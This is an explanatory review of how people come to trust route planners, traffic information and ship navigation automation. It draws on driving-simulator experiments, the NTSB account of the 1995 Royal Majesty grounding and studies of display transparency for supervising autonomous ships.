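People who can't check a route planner's results have to judge it by other signs. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, De Vries and Midden (2003) told participants what other people thought of a route planner and let them watch it work, but didn't show them how good its routes were. Other people's opinions influenced trust, at least at first. Seeing the planner work in a seemingly random way affected trust beyond the effect of those opinions, and seeing it work in a seemingly consistent way weakened the effect of negative opinions.

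Advice must differ from a driver's usual route for the driver's choice to show whether they follow it. The mathematical model in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) has the same limit.

A navigation system can save drivers time only by suggesting a route they would not have taken anyway, and drivers may resist such advice. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a simulator study of real-time driving advice, drivers found advice more realistic when it matched what they would normally do, and some found other advice annoying or frustrating. Eight of the 16 drivers said they would ignore at least some of the advice because they had lost trust in the system.

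### How accurate traffic information has to be

In the 1990s, researchers began to study how drivers respond to incorrect traffic information. Fox (1996), in *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*, planned an experiment to test Muir's theory of trust on a system that reported congestion. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz describe a similar experiment in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998).

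Forty-eight drivers from the Seattle area each made four simulated trips, each with seven road sections. Before entering a section, drivers had to ask the system about traffic there. They began each trip with a potential bonus of $15. Each slower choice cost them up to $2.14, and each section with heavy traffic cost them half of the remaining bonus. Two trips were in Seattle and two in an invented city with the same road layout but unfamiliar streets. The traffic information was always correct on the first two trips. On the last two, it was wrong about two of the seven sections for one group of drivers (71% accuracy) and about four for the other group (43%).

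In a study by Kantowitz and colleagues, drivers trusted a route guidance system less when its information was wrong, and less at 43% accuracy than at 71%. Trust recovered after correct reports, but less fully in the 43% group, where it fell below drivers' confidence in themselves. The researchers conclude that drivers accept information that is 71% accurate, and recommend that designers aim higher. But they tested no level between 43% and 71%, so acceptance could drop sharply anywhere in that range. The lower level is also extreme, because if every report is either "light" or "heavy" traffic, a driver who assumed the opposite of each one would be right 57% of the time.

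Local knowledge made drivers worse at using correct information. When the system was fully accurate, they lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in the invented city, although they asked for information about equally often in both. Average trust did not clearly differ between the cities, but self-confidence was higher in Seattle (76.6 out of 100, compared with 71.7). Like Patton's experiments with ships, this suggests that people can use an aid less because they trust themselves more, even if they trust the aid just as much.

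Drivers also asked for information more often when it was inaccurate, about 35 times per trip versus 27, so their use of the system rose as their trust fell. They also followed less of their planned route (47.5% versus 64.6%). Practice or boredom may explain some of these differences, because the trips with inaccurate information always came last.

Trust was similar after the system missed heavy traffic (68.8) and after it reported heavy traffic on a clear road (71.3). On real roads, drivers would notice fewer false reports of traffic, because they would avoid the road and never learn that it was clear. A system that often reported false jams could therefore seem perfect to drivers who always followed it, even though they would lose time.

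Even well-calibrated trust may not help people find the errors in a plan. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, people checked truck allocations from a planning aid whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. They trusted the less accurate aids less, but they also checked the plans less accurately when the aid was imperfect. People who reported more experience with path planning and AI algorithms checked less accurately, perhaps because they were overconfident in their expertise.

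### Why drivers accept navigation systems

Surveys of navigation systems, like those of automated cars, often use the technology acceptance model. In *Who is communicatively more responsible behind the wheel*, perceived usefulness predicted whether drivers intended to use a navigation system, and drivers considered the system more useful in less familiar places. This fits the Seattle experiment, where drivers made better use of traffic information in the city they didn't know.

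Park and Kim surveyed 1,181 drivers for *Driver acceptance of car navigation systems* and found that the system's perceived speed and its accuracy in locating the car were key influences on acceptance. Drivers can judge both directly, for example by seeing whether the dot on the map is on the right street. They may therefore accept a system because it does these things well, without knowing whether it picks the fastest route.

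Drivers can also reject a system for reasons unrelated to its advice. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, note that some built-in systems are too complex, have old maps or lack live traffic data, so drivers have turned to phone apps such as Google Maps and Waze. Perceived safety probably matters less for these apps than for automated cars, because an app can distract a driver but doesn't steer the car.

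### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

It can be far more dangerous at sea to follow a route without checking it. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See cite the accident as an example of people trusting automation when they shouldn't.

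*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) reconstructs the ship's voyage from Bermuda to Boston, which began at about noon on 9 June. The autopilot followed a programmed track and used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the receiver's antenna cable connection began to fail. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It did not account for sideways drift, so wind and sea could push the ship west-southwest while the display showed it on course.

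The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for this mark. The manufacturer had assumed that a receiver without satellite data would stop sending positions or keep sending the same one. The map on the bridge's main console therefore kept showing the ship within 200 metres of its track.

The officers had many chances to discover the error over the next 33 hours.

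| Possible check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Letters on the GPS display indicating dead reckoning | The letters were small, and officers read the coordinates without noticing them |
| GPS receiver's alarm | It chirped for one second, in the chart room behind the console |
| Autopilot's position alarm | It compared two dead-reckoning positions based on the same heading and speed, so they agreed |
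| Hourly positions on a paper chart | Officers took them from the GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Officers did not compare it carefully with the GPS |
| Depth alarm | It was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the two positions would have been about 14 miles apart by then. This discrepancy supports the NTSB's conclusion that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

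At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket, but he took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the traffic lanes but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported blue and white water ahead. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and five minutes later it ran aground.

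### Why trust is only part of the explanation

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes. The GPS had worked well for years, and the officers had also learned to depend on the autopilot's position alarm. When something blocked the satellite signal on earlier voyages, the map had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so the officers had some reason to take the alarm's silence as a sign of good data. This is reliance in the narrow sense, and it failed here because the alarm could not detect this fault.

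Less trust might have prevented the accident, but so might a loud external alarm. If the installer had connected one to the GPS receiver, even an officer who trusted the system completely would have learned of the fault soon after leaving Bermuda. The NTSB also blamed the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it and the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident and received three weeks of on-the-job training.

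The captain relied on his officers as well as the display, and repeatedly asked them whether they had seen the buoys. This check failed because the chief officer had probably misidentified the first buoy and the second officer lied about the next. Part of the captain's mistake was therefore trusting his officers.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticises the NTSB for focusing on automation and virtually ignoring basic seamanship. This criticism is too strong, because the NTSB also named the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course as a probable cause. But overtrust is hard to separate from poor seamanship in this case, because nobody measured the officers' trust, and an officer who ignores lights and lies about a buoy may be careless or unwilling to admit a mistake.

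### Navigators and autonomous ships

A person on shore might supervise an autonomous ship's navigation and take over when necessary. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe) identifies unforeseen risks of collision and grounding as a key challenge when no navigator is on board. The supervisor would need to understand what the ship is going to do and why, without being able to see its surroundings directly.

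Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes an experiment and the design work that preceded it. To decide what a display should show, van de Merwe observed 11 navigators and interviewed them about how they avoid collisions, then developed designs in workshops with five navigators.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

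Greater transparency improved navigators' awareness of the situation without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but navigators with more transparent displays still understood the system's reasoning well. However, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore urge caution about using such displays when time is short. Ten extra seconds of reading could matter a great deal if a supervisor had one minute to prevent a collision.

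The experiment tested how well navigators understood the system, not how much they trusted it or whether they would overrule a bad manoeuvre. A display of the system's inputs might have helped the officers of the Royal Majesty if it had shown prominently that the position came from dead reckoning. The GPS receiver did show this, but in small letters that they overlooked.

*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a simulator study in which navigators received advice but stayed in control, much like drivers using a navigation system. An electronic chart suggested a route that either avoided another ship or kept the same course and speed, in line with the international collision rules. The researchers then asked navigators how trustworthy and interpretable the system was and how to improve it. These interviews can help designers, but navigators'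 opinions of a system only roughly indicate whether they would follow its advice.

Autonomous ships will also meet ships with human crews. Song (2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers this mixed traffic, including how to evaluate human trust and how autonomous ships could navigate more like people. The navigator of a crewed ship can't decline an autonomous ship's chosen route and has to predict whether that ship will give way. Familiar manoeuvres could make this easier to predict, but they could also cause overtrust if the autonomous ship handled ordinary encounters like a person and unusual ones very differently.
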